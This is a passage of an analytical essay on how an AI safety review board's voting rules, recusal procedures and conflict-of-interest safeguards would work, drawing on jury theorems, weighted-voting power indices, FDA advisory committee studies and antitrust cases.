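Suppose each independent judges a case correctly with probability 0.7, whether or not the company broke the rule, and that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose also that all six developers always vote against penalties. If a fine requires a majority of the full board, all seven independents must then vote for it. The board would almost never fine an innocent company, but it would also fine only about 8% of violators (0.7 to the 7th power).

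If only the seven independents vote and four votes are enough to pass a fine, the chance of punishing a real violation is about 87%. This is the sum of the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them judge correctly. The chance of punishing an innocent company is about 13%. Requiring five votes would lower these figures to 65% and 3%.

Which rule is better depends on how common violations are and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose ten of every 100 cases that reach the board are real violations. If a penalty needs four votes, the independents would punish about nine violators and 11 innocent companies, so more than half of the penalties would be wrong. If it needs five, they would punish six or seven violators and about three innocent companies. The lower threshold is then better only if a missed violation does about four times as much harm as a wrongful penalty. If half the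 cases were real violations, the lower threshold would be better even if a missed violation did only half as much harm as a wrongful penalty.

Four to one seems too high for a late incident report and is surely too low for a safeguard against helping someone grow a dangerous virus. The harm from a wrongful penalty also varies. An order to repeat a test delays a company by a few days, while a ban on sales could ruin it. A single threshold for every sanction therefore makes little sense, and a body could reasonably let four independents order a retest but require five or six for a long suspension.

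The board loses useful votes if it excludes developers who would have voted honestly. If all six developers judged as well as the independents and voted accordingly, a majority of the 13 would punish 94% of violators and 6% of innocent companies, both better than the seven independents achieve alone. With three honest developers and three who always voted no, the board would punish 65% of violators. With one honest developer and five who always voted no, it would punish 26%. These figures assume that developers are no better judges than outsiders, although they may well know more. The gain from their votes is still modest compared with what the board loses if they vote as a bloc, and they could share most of their knowledge by giving evidence.

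### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The improvement from seven honest voters to 13 is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. If the members' judgements are statistically independent and each member has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with each increase in the (odd) number of members and approaches certainty as the group grows.

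Majority voting is like repeatedly tossing a coin weighted towards the right answer. The wrong side may come up more often in a few tosses, but it almost certainly will not in a thousand. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 87% in a group of seven and 94% in a group of 13. The theorem also implies that if members are wrong more often than right, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

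Independence is the assumption most likely to fail on a review board. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it does not make their errors independent, because the same things may have misled all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared distractions such as noise or heat. The independents on a review board may all have read the same file, written by the developer. If that file leaves out a failed test, all seven may miss the problem.

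An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the file points towards the truth in three cases out of four, and each member is then right 90% of the time. In the fourth case the file is misleading, and each member is right only 10% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time on average, but the board performs very differently.

| Votes needed, of 7 independents | Violators punished, separate errors | Innocent punished, separate errors | Violators punished, shared file | Innocent punished, shared file |
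|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| 6 | 33% | 0.4% | 64% | 21% |
| 7 | 8% | 0.02% | 36% | 12% |

When members make errors independently, raising the threshold from four votes to five cuts wrongful penalties from 13% to 3%. When the errors come from a shared file, the same change cuts them only from 25% to 24%, because nearly all members usually believe a misleading file. In that case, a higher threshold does very little to protect a company from wrongful penalties, and a second source of evidence does much more.

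More members would not help much either. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proved a version of the theorem for groups with shared influences. As such a group grows, its accuracy rises towards a limit, which is the share of cases where the evidence points the right way plus half the share where it points neither way. In the example the limit is 75%, and seven members nearly reach it.

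Condorcet also assumed equally able members. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and the board adds two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the expert would have done better alone. This is a risk for boards that recruit retired judges or bank supervisors, although nobody can measure members' accuracy in advance and the supposed expert may be the one with ties to a developer. Discussion before the vote can give the weaker members the expert's information, but it also makes members' judgements more alike, which leaves fewer separate checks on an error.

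### Why unanimity may not protect the innocent

So far, we have assumed that each independent member votes according to their own evidence. A member who considers when their vote would change the outcome may vote differently. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) used a model of jury trials to show that such voting can make unanimity a poor protection for innocent defendants.

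Suppose the seven independents must be unanimous to impose a fine. Each has examined the case privately, and one member's evidence suggests that the company is innocent. Because a single no vote blocks the fine, this member's vote matters only if the other six all vote yes. But six yes votes would suggest that six people had found evidence of a violation. If violation and innocence were equally likely at the outset and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, six findings against the company and one in its favour put the odds of a violation at about 69 to 1. The member therefore has good reason to ignore their own evidence and vote for the fine.

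The others can reason in the same way, and then a yes vote is no longer reliable evidence of a violation. In the model, members who found evidence of a violation end up always voting yes, and those who found evidence of innocence vote yes just often enough that neither vote looks better to them. If members regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, those with evidence of innocence would vote yes about 70% of the time. The board would then punish 52% of violators and 19% of innocent companies. A simple majority of the same seven people, each voting on their own evidence, would punish 87% of violators and 13% of innocent companies, so unanimity does worse on both counts.

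Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that the risk to the innocent can increase with the size of the jury. On the same assumptions, a board of three that required unanimity would punish 14% of innocent companies, and a board of 13 would punish 21%. The result depends on how cautious the members are. If they were willing to punish only when at least 90% sure, a board of seven that required unanimity would punish only about 0.5% of innocent companies, but it would also catch only 16% of violators.

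The model applies even to a board that never adopted a unanimity rule. If six developers always vote no on the 13-seat board, a simple majority requires yes votes from all seven independents. The independents may realise this and start voting yes despite their doubts. The 8% and 0.02% in the earlier example would then become 52% and 19%, and the developers' bloc voting would make wrongful penalties much more likely.

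People do vote this way, at least in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three or six people making a jury-like choice under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but the groups' decisions did not fully match its predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that members vote strategically, but weaker evidence that unanimity harms the innocent.

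Real juries talk before they vote, and a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial, after which prosecutors can try the case again. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that unanimity looks much better once a model includes deliberation and mistrials. Jurors who can describe their evidence to one another have less need to infer it by imagining how the others will vote. When a split jury causes a mistrial, a single vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant, and a single vote to convict can leave the defendant open to a retrial.

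A review board would discuss its cases, but its rules would determine whether it had anything like a mistrial. If a failed motion closed the case, the company would avoid an adverse finding whenever the motion fell even one vote short. The rules could instead require more testing and a second vote when the board was divided. That would make a high threshold less dangerous, although a company whose model was already on sale could benefit from the delay.

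### Votes weighted by computing power or fees

A review body need not give every member one vote. Large developers might ask for votes in proportion to the fees they pay or the computing power they use. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their influence. In a well-known example from *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011), three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The member with 1 vote has as much influence as the member with 49, because each can pass a decision only with the support of the member with 50.

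The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting the winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without them. Three coalitions can win here. Both members are critical in the coalition with 50 and 49 votes and in the coalition with 50 and 1. When all three vote yes, only the largest is critical, because the coalition would still win if either of the others left. The largest member is therefore critical three times and each of the others once. Dividing by the total of five gives the largest member 3/5 of the power and each of the others 1/5, so the member with 49 votes has as much power as the member with one.

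If votes followed fees, the second company would have paid 49 times as much as the third for the same influence. Small members can also pay and get no influence. *Approximating power by weights* (2018) describes a company whose three main shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%. Under a simple majority, any two of the three can win, so they have equal power, while the remaining shareholders together cannot change the result of any vote. Small developers on a body with similar weights would have no say in its decisions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but could never affect the result.

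The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each member country the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial quota. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for all 191 members. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, but when a decision needs half the votes, it has 23.26% of the power, because the other votes are split among many smaller countries that rarely all vote against it. A threshold of 58% would reduce its share of the power to 16.93%, and most other members' power would also roughly match their share of the votes. However, only 26% of all possible coalitions could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

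Some IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, and for these the index can mislead. The American power share falls to 2.90%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, even though only the United States can block such a decision alone. All the other countries together have just 83.51% of the votes. The American share is so low because almost every winning coalition at 85% needs nearly all its large members, so many countries are critical at once.

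The same thing happens on the 13-seat board if the six developers always vote together. Under a simple majority, the bloc holds 46% of the votes but 90% of the power, because it needs only one independent to win. At two-thirds, its power share drops to 49%, even though it gains a veto over every decision, because it now needs three independents to pass a motion. The size of the smallest blocking coalition is the better measure for sanctions, which developers mostly want to stop, while the Banzhaf index is more useful for decisions they want to pass, such as lenient rules or quick approvals.

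When one member is very large, the distribution of power depends heavily on the voting threshold. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a rough plan for a group of democratic countries to build AGI together, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would be based on investment, and the United States would have 52%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other members' Banzhaf power over them would be zero.

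Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, any four could block a decision. The United States could also block one alone, since the others would have only 48% of the votes. The plan gives the United States a majority to make joining politically acceptable, and the second condition stops it from outvoting its partners on major decisions. A review body that had to give its largest funder many votes could add a similar condition, but it would have to require the consent of independent members, because requiring the consent of other developers would create another industry veto.

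Computing power would be an especially awkward basis for votes. A company that opened a large data centre could gain votes within months, and each change would alter every member's power in ways that are hard to foresee. A member may even gain power by losing votes. Petróczy cites a study of a proposed change to the IMF's rules that would have reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power. Independent members, who pay no fees and train no models, would have no votes under this formula unless the rules gave them a fixed share.

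### Votes on the rules inside AI chips

Thresholds also matter in proposals to build safety rules into hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips with a secure processor that would block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if enough of the participants, mainly governments, had signed them cryptographically.

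One option is a k-of-n rule, under which an update needs k of the n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and large multinational companies might negotiate votes of their own. If a major state cannot block an update by itself, the others could collude on rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to settle a political dispute or to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie say the state needs n − k votes to protect itself, but it needs n − k + 1. With 13 votes and a threshold of nine, a state would need five votes to block an update, because if it had four, the other nine could still pass it.

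They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. Their basic design gives one to each member of a small group of approvers, who must all sign every change. This protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. It also slows changes, which matters when the technology is moving fast. But they see a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, since this could prevent a single country from gaining too much power. States might accept such a rule if they could not tell in advance which of them it would be used against.

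A veto is more dangerous if the current rules have an expiry date. In the basic design, each set of rules might last three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, every chip would lock down, so a single approver could hold out for concessions. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would gain the most from refusing, because only everyone else's chips would stop working.

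Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if one signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If there were only three approvers and an extension needed two, any two could threaten to withhold their approval until the third agreed to their demands.

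A review body could use expiry dates without giving any developer a veto. Its approval of a model might lapse after three months unless four of the seven independents voted to renew it. Developers could not keep a doubtful approval in force by blocking a vote to withdraw it, and they would have a reason to supply new evidence before the deadline. Four independents could end an approval by refusing to renew it, so the body would need to give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Otherwise, companies would find it hard to build a business on a model that might have to leave the market at the end of any quarter.

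## Recusal when a member's own case is decided

A developer with a seat on the board will eventually face a vote on its own conduct. Most people would agree that it should not take part, and the UN Charter similarly requires states to abstain from some Security Council votes on disputes to which they are party. But a badly written recusal rule can protect the accused company almost as well as its own vote would. Thomas would let companies appeal enforcement decisions to the board but does not mention recusal.

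### Who declares, who decides and who leaves the room

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts. They often vote on whether the FDA should approve a new drug, but the agency makes the final decision. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the FDA handles committee members' conflicts of interest.

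Before each FDA advisory committee meeting, members fill in a form listing relevant investments, jobs, consulting work and grants, including those of their spouses and dependent children. FDA's ethics staff, not the other committee members, decide whether there is a conflict. They can exclude the member or seek a waiver on the grounds that the committee needs the member's expertise or the interest is too small to matter. FDA must publish each financial waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. A separate test covers members who have no money at stake but whose relationships might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality.

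Recusals are fairly rare. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the two committees that review opioids held 17 meetings and sent members 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. Over a slightly shorter period, the cancer drug committee sent 673 invitations, which led to 57 recusals and 24 waivers.

The FDA relies on what members disclose and does not check other sources. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026. A body reviewing AI safety claims could avoid these weaknesses by checking members' disclosures against company filings and putting its test for conflicts in its bylaws.

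Who rules on recusal matters even more on a board with developer members. If excluding a member required a two-thirds vote of the 13-seat board, five developers could block it and keep the accused company in the vote. An accused company also has a reason to challenge strict independent members, since a sanction becomes harder to pass each time one is excluded. An ethics officer or retired judge whom the developers cannot dismiss would be a safer choice than the board or an industry chair.

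A member who steps aside but stays in the room can still influence the others, who may have to work with that person on the next case. The accused company's representative should therefore answer questions and then leave before the board deliberates. The company needs to see the evidence against it, but a rival that steps aside does not and should not receive the file, which might describe the accused company's training methods or an unfixed weakness in its safeguards.

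### Counting the votes that remain

The 13-seat board normally needs a two-thirds majority, or nine votes, to impose a fine, so five members can block one. If the accused developer steps aside and the rules still require nine votes, its absence has the same effect as a vote against, and four of the other 12 members can block the fine. If the threshold becomes two-thirds of the remaining 12, the fine needs eight votes, and blocking it again takes five members.

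The difference grows as more developers step aside.

| Developers who step aside | Voters left | Members who can block if 9 votes are still needed | Votes needed at two-thirds of those left | Members who can block at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | No fine can pass | 6 | 3 |
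| 6 | 7 | No fine can pass | 5 | 3 |

If the threshold stays at nine votes, a ruling against the accused company becomes harder to reach each time another developer properly recuses itself. The rules can prevent this by setting the threshold at two-thirds of the members entitled to vote on the case.

Even then, one recusal does not end the industry's veto. The five remaining developers are exactly enough to block a fine, and if a second developer steps aside, the other four can still block it. If three step aside, the remaining three cannot, and the seven independents can pass a fine without any developer's vote if they all agree. Under a simple majority, a single recusal does not change the number of votes needed, which is seven with either 12 or 13 members voting.

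For approvals, a fixed threshold has the opposite effect. A developer that steps aside while the board considers its new model would need nine votes from the other 12 members, so its absence would count against it. A body might want to be that strict about dangerous models, but it should decide so before its first close vote. It also needs a minimum number of voters and some substitute independent members, so that illness and recusals cannot leave three people to decide a major case.

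### Investors, suppliers, customers and rivals

The accused company is rarely the only one with an interest in its case, because large AI companies own parts of one another and sell one another computing power. Amazon will hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to the amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it exchanged all its convertible loans to Anthropic for shares, but it has declined to waive a cap on its ownership. Google has a cap of 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

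These shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, but the companies still depend on each other. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25% in June and about 27% in October 2025. In the quarter to September, it also received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites Microsoft's filing. Amazon has invested in OpenAI too, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*. OpenAI has cloud agreements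 with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft has also begun to compete with OpenAI by training its own models.

A shareholder without votes cannot tell Anthropic what to do, but it loses money if a sanction lowers the share price. Each $1 change in that price changes the value of Google's stake by about $1.8 billion, so a suspension that lowered a $70 share price by a tenth would cost Google about $12.6 billion on paper.

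A recusal rule for companies also needs to measure financial interests differently from a rule for people. When FDA granted the opioid committees' only waiver, it considered that the member's shares in two competing firms made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Google's Anthropic shares are worth about 4% of Google's parent company, so a stake of well over $100 billion would look minor by the same measure. A threshold set as a fixed sum, or as a percentage of the accused company, would work better.

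Suppose that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI held the six developer seats on the 13-seat board, and that everyone with one of the ties described above had to step aside with the accused.

| Company under review | Linked developers | Developers left to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Meta, OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Anthropic, Meta |
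| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| Meta | None | The other five |

Other deals between these companies would shorten the last column further. In a case against Anthropic, nine members would be left to vote. Meta and OpenAI together could not block a fine that needed two-thirds of those members, or six votes, but either could block it alone if it still needed nine.

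But Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic and might gain if it were punished. Excluding direct rivals as well would exclude every developer on the board, since they all compete with one another. It would be simpler to bar developers from voting on individual cases. The seven independents could decide those by four or five votes, and developers could still vote on general rules, which don't single out any company.

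Independents would sometimes have to step aside too. A director from a bank that runs its customer service on the accused company's model would not want the board to suspend that model. An independent who used to work for a developer should stay out of that company's cases for several years, and should never judge a model they helped to build.

Members who represent the public can have less obvious ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies than to its scientific members. An AI review body would need to consider similar ties when a member comes from a charity or university laboratory that depends on a developer's grants.

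### What the votes of drug advisers show

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, compared the votes of FDA advisers with and without ties to drug companies, using public transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict, but only about 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

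The voting analysis covered 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. Lurie and colleagues then excluded unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts, leaving 23 meetings in which they could compare members who had heard the same evidence. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to do so. Members with ties to the drug's own maker were an estimated 26% less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from 11 meetings and its margin of error was too wide to support a conclusion in either direction.

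Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the count less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. It would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

It seems odd that members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that FDA's screening may have excluded the people closest to the drug's maker, or that a tie to any drug company may reflect a friendly attitude towards the whole industry. If the second explanation is right, a rule that covers only ties to the accused company will miss some of the bias.

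Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of voting in its favour.

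If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, these odds would imply about 69% for a member tied only to the company and 88% for one who sat on its advisory board. Lurie and colleagues did not separate exclusive ties from mixed ones, which may be one reason they found no effect for ties to the drug's own maker. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, "Not all ties are alike," and warned against simply counting them.

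On this evidence, a researcher who advises only Anthropic is a greater risk in an Anthropic case than one who also advises Google and OpenAI. An employee of the accused company has the most exclusive tie. Neither study measured how employment affects votes, because drug companies' employees do not vote on the FDA's committees, but a salary probably matters at least as much as a consulting fee.

Observational studies like these can show that financial ties and votes are correlated, but not that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may choose an adviser who already admires its drug. A yes vote may also be correct, and people with ties may know more. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used a statistical model to separate skill from bias and found that industry ties were associated with more of each. They estimated that removing the ties would have only a small effect on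 votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' ties affected vote outcomes.

Small biases can still decide a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. In a later review of cancer drugs, one of six outcomes would have changed without the conflicted members' votes, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. These cases attracted attention because the conflicted votes mattered, so they do not show how often conflicts change outcomes.

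The studies give a good reason to exclude people with a close tie to one company, but much less support for banning everyone who has ever worked with the industry.

### Splitting members into groups that judge each other

Ordinary recusal does not work when members compete over a limited number of places. Suppose the body can audit only two of six companies in depth, and each company names those it thinks most need an audit. A rule against voting on one's own case would not help much. If companies A and E were tied for the second audit, A could avoid being audited by naming E, even if it had no doubts about E.

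Economists call a selection rule impartial if no one's vote can affect whether they are chosen. *Impartial nominations for a prize* (Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin, 2013) studies such rules for groups that choose one winner from among their members. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies groups that choose several of their own members. One of its methods splits the members at random into two groups and selects from each group using only the other group's votes.

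For the audits, A, B and C might form one group and D, E and F the other. If E and F name A while D names B, the audit for the first group goes to A. A's own ballot can't change that, because it affects only which of D, E and F is audited. A therefore has no selfish reason to misreport its doubts about them.

The method loses some information. If A and C also had doubts about B, B would have three nominations to A's two, but the rule would ignore the two from B's own group and still audit A. Alon and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the chosen members' votes with the most votes any choice could have received. With two random groups, the chosen members get at least a quarter of that maximum on average. The guarantee approaches the maximum when a body selects many members and uses more groups.

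The groups must be drawn at random, because with permanent groups the rule would miss every well-founded suspicion between companies in the same group. Alon and colleagues proved that any impartial rule that uses no randomness and always selects a fixed number of members, fewer than all, has a similar flaw. In some cases it will choose only members whom nobody named and pass over one whom somebody did.

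Impartial selection does not stop deals between members. A and D could agree not to name each other, making both less likely to face an audit. Alon and colleagues also proved that a rule that withstands deals between even two members can do little better than choosing at random. With six companies and two audits, a random draw captures on average a third of the nominations that the best choice would, and no rule that withstands such deals can guarantee more than two-fifths.

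The model also assumes that members care only about whether they are chosen themselves, which is not true of companies that own shares in one another. Google, for example, would have a reason to spare Anthropic if they were in different groups. The body could put linked companies in the same group, where their votes about each other would not count. But among the six developers in the earlier example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so all five would have to be in one group, with Meta alone in the other. The method would suit a body with more members and fewer ties between them, or choosing outside reviewers from different universities and testing firms.

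### Experts who testify but do not vote

Critics of strict recusal argue that it removes the people who understand the subject best, and evidence from FDA's drug committees gives this argument some support. A 2007 law limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers FDA could grant, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the 2007 law led to a sharp drop in the average expertise of committee members. Votes for approval also became more common, although the law's supporters presumably expected the opposite. Other things may have changed in those years, but an AI body should take the result seriously.

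Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees kept conflicts to at most 20% of appearances, and concluded that FDA could find experts without ties if it tried.

Experts can also contribute without voting. FDA's drug committees may include an industry representative who joins the discussion but has no vote. The agency can also invite guest speakers who have financial ties, as long as they declare them. At the 17 opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests. An AI review body could ask a rival's engineers whether a test was hard enough, or ask staff from the company under review to explain how a safeguard works, but only independent members would vote.

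Discussion seems to help committees reach the right answer. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a working paper based on transcripts of FDA meetings, finds that deliberation makes the committees' decisions significantly more accurate. But this does not mean that everyone who takes part in the discussion needs a vote.

Testimony can mislead as well as inform. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, members of the public with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in favour of the product. This pattern was much clearer than the one for committee members' votes. Drug companies had paid for some of these speakers to travel to the meetings. The FDA encourages but does not require public speakers to disclose their interests. In April 2025 its commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from the committees wherever the law allowed,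 although those on the drug committees already had no vote.

An AI review body should require all witnesses to declare their ties before speaking, and should hear from experts at more than one company on any disputed test. If the independent members have a technical question during their private discussion, they can send it to the witnesses in writing. They can then show the answers to the accused company, with any rival's trade secrets removed, and let it reply.

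## Collusion and hostility among rival developers

When an accused developer recuses itself, its competitors still vote. They may be lenient because they expect to be accused soon themselves, or punish it because they want its customers. They can also do both, sparing one another while harassing an outsider.

### Why rivals might spare one another

Suppose the independent members are one vote short of the threshold for a fine, and a developer member could supply that vote. Voting for the fine would earn the developer g dollars, mostly from sales that the fined company loses. But it would also end an unspoken understanding that developers do not vote to fine one another.

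Game theorists call this a repeated game, because the same players meet many times and can respond to what the others did earlier. Let v be the amount by which the understanding leaves the developer better off in an average period, and let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Leniency in the next period is worth δv today, leniency in the period after that is worth δ²v, and so on. The series adds up to δv/(1 − δ), so the developer does better by sparing its rival if

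δv/(1 − δ) > g

For example, suppose a board with six developer members hears one case a quarter, equally likely to concern any of them. A fine and its conditions cost the punished company $60 million, and each rival gains $5 million. If the understanding collapsed and every case ended in a fine, a developer would on average lose $60 million in one case out of six and gain $5 million in each of the other five, so v, its average loss, is about $5.8 million a quarter. If a dollar next quarter is worth 95 cents today, future leniency is worth about $111 million, and no developer would give that up for $5 million.

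| Board | Value of future leniency | Would a developer break ranks for $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers, one case a quarter, open votes | $111 million | No |
| One case every two years | $11 million | No |
| One case every five years | $3 million | Yes |
| Twelve developers, one case a quarter | $8 million | No, but only just |
| Votes secret, 10% chance that the others find out | $11 million | No |
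| Votes secret, 2% chance that the others find out | $2 million | Yes |

Frequent cases and open votes help developers collude. In this example, a secret ballot prevents collusion only if the chance of discovering how a developer voted is below about 4.5%.

The number of members may matter less than it does in the table. In the row for 12 developers, each rival is still assumed to gain $5 million from a fine. If more rivals divide the same $25 million in lost sales, the gain from breaking the understanding and the value of leniency both shrink, so the understanding stays about as strong. Small groups still have an advantage because their members can more easily work out who broke the understanding.

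The inequality shows only that leniency can last once it has begun. Developers that start out hostile may stay hostile, since a developer that is lenient on its own gets nothing in return. A single very valuable case can also end mutual leniency. A developer about to launch a competing model would vote to delay a rival's release if the delay were worth more than $111 million to it.

### When a rival wants a penalty

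Thomas relies partly on such rivalry to keep a review body strict. Thomas argues that every rule burdens some developers more than others, so some frontier company will always benefit from enforcing a given standard. For instance, a company that has already paid for strong protection against model theft gains when the body punishes a competitor that has not.

Rivals don't always gain from strict enforcement against each other. If all the developers report safety incidents late, strict enforcement may hurt them all about equally. Even when one company would benefit, it has only one vote, and it will vote for enforcement only if its gain exceeds the value of future leniency. Shareholdings between AI companies also reduce that gain. Thomas does not depend on rivalry alone. He would also give the body a legal duty to enforce its rules and let the supervising agency act directly against a developer.

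Where Thomas is right, a different danger is that a rival votes according to what it can win, which may have little to do with how unsafe the accused company's model is. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. A rival can also ask for another round of tests, which may cost the competitor as much as a fine.

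Companies have used older safety bodies against their rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had developed a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the leading manufacturer, who was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee, helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that made the new device sound unsafe, and the manufacturer used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although the full subcommittee had never voted on the reply.

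Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

### The NASD "odd-eighths" affair

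The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a predecessor of FINRA, was both too lenient and too hostile. In the early 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, each posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The inside spread, which is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, was a cost to investors.

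NASDAQ dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no quotes ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. Quoting only in quarters kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The pattern suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

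Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly quoted many more prices in odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day.

The Justice Department sued 24 Nasdaq securities firms and settled with them on the same day in July 1996. *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms With Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996) alleges that traders telephoned anyone who quoted a price in odd eighths of a dollar and told them to correct it. Some traders refused to deal with those who persisted. Firms taught new traders that such quotes were unprofessional, and a trader who broke the convention might be told, "You're spoiling it for everybody." The settlement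 required the firms to record some of their traders' calls and let government lawyers arrive unannounced to listen in.

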